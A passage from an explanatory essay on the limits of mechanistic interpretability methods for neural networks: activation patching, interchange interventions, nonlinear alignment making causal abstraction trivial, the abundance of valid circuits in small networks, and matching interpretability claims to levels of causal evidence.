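and h₁ equals h₂ on every prompt. If all four are 1, then y = 1. Patching h₂ to 3 makes y = −1 and flips the decision. The arrow from h₂ to y is real, but on ordinary runs h₁ and h₂ always cancel and play no part in the decision. Grant and colleagues consider such an exact balance unlikely in practice. In another of their examples, a patch flips the decision by activating a ReLU unit that is silent on every natural input.

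Grant and colleagues partly address this by training the intervention to keep altered states close to natural ones that have the same values of the variables of interest. On synthetic data, this reduced the distance between the distributions of altered and natural states from 0.043 to 0.024. The interventions had the predicted effect 97.7% of the time with this training and 98.1% without it, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee that the states are natural. The training reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural states, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to distinguish them.

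### Testing a simpler algorithm

Even if experiments confirmed every arrow among 156 components, the graph could be too complicated to understand. Causal abstraction tests whether a simpler algorithm describes the same computation. The researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm its own set of activations and a rule for translating their values into a value of that variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then making it in the algorithm.

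The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces the activations for one of the algorithm's variables with their values on a source input. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. After they merge some of its parts, it computes

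Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂)

The proposed abstraction of the network is an algorithm that checks which number is larger and outputs it. The two agree on every ordinary input, but not under interchange interventions. With (5, 3) as the base and (1, 4) as the source, the intervention sets Y₁ to 0 and Y₂ to 3 in the network, so the output is 5.5. In the algorithm, it switches the result of the check to the second number, so the output is 3. They differ because the network adds half the difference between the numbers to half their sum instead of selecting one of them. An interchange intervention can therefore rule out an algorithm that predicts every ordinary output correctly.

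### How flexible can the translation be?

Language models rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activation vector and assigns variables to the rotated coordinates. A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

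- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer's state identifies the input.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is injectivity, meaning that different inputs produce different layer states. This same property undermines faithfulness between layers. If a layer's state identifies the input, a complicated enough translation can compute the algorithm's output for that input after a swap, then map to a state that produces the same output. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the translation performed.

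Sutter and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the two names. With a nonlinear translation, accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer translation was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear translations were nearly perfect only once that model was fully trained.

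The theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But the experiments measured accuracy on held-out examples, so overfitting cannot explain the results. Researchers can avoid the problem by requiring a linear translation, but they must then assume that the model stores its variables linearly. They can also fit the same kind of translation to an untrained model. If it is just as accurate there, its accuracy on the trained model is not evidence of what that model learned.

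### Many circuits can pass the same test

Even without flexible translations, interventions may not single out one explanation. For example, when A and B are both on in the OR gate, C stays on if we keep only A, only B, or both. If the test is whether a circuit can reproduce the output by itself, all three of these circuits pass.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

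They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

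These networks are far simpler than language models, and some of the circuits may differ only in parts that contribute little. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. There is still only one correct answer about how a given patch changes the output on a given prompt. The ambiguity arises when researchers summarise many such answers as "the circuit" or "the algorithm".

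### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should match each claim to one of Judea Pearl's three levels of evidence: associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. For example, if patching a group of heads changes a model's answers, that supports a claim about the effect of this patch on the prompts tested. It does not show that the heads are the only mechanism or that the result holds for other prompts.

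In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely. The figure therefore reflects unclear wording as well as overstatement, and they do not take it to mean that the findings are unreliable.

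They place necessity at the third level, counterfactuals, because it concerns whether a particular output would have changed without a component. In medicine, no experiment can test this directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time. In a transformer, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one head ablated and the rest of the model intact. Because the forward pass is deterministic, the second run shows what the model would have output with that head ablated. Counterfactuals are still difficult to test when the claim is about a concept such as honesty, because researchers may not know which activations represent it.

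Neel Nanda and colleagues propose a more pragmatic approach, which Joshi and colleagues discuss. Researchers would choose measurable tasks that bear on an ultimate goal and judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on those tasks. If adding a vector to the activations reliably makes a model refuse harmful requests, the vector may be useful whether or not the model has a single variable for refusal. On this view, it doesn't matter if thousands of circuits are valid, as long as the chosen one predicts and controls the behaviour of interest.

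Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task justifies wider use only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on SAE features, which have failed when the data changed. The pragmatic approach is strongest when researchers can test a method under the conditions where they will use it. It offers less assurance about rare failures that the test prompts never trigger, and a correct account of the mechanism would be more valuable in those cases.
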